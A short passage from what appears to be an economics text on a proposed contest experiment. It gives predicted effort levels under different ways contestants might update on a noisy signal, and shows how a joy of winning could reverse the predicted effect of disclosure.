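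The noisy signal would test whether contestants follow Bayes' rule. With A at 1, total effort should be 0.951 if A updates correctly, 1.020 if A ignores the signal, and 0.820 if A takes it at face value and B knows this. Paying B for an accurate guess of A's effort after each message would also show whether contestants predict how their rivals react to news.

The experimenters would have to measure joy of winning separately, perhaps by having the same people compete for a worthless prize. If winning itself is worth more than about 1.29 to everyone, the prediction for A at 5 reverses and silence becomes the better policy. The prediction for A at 1 holds however much people enjoy winning. For example, if winning itself were worth 1, silence would still produce 21% more effort than disclosure in that case.
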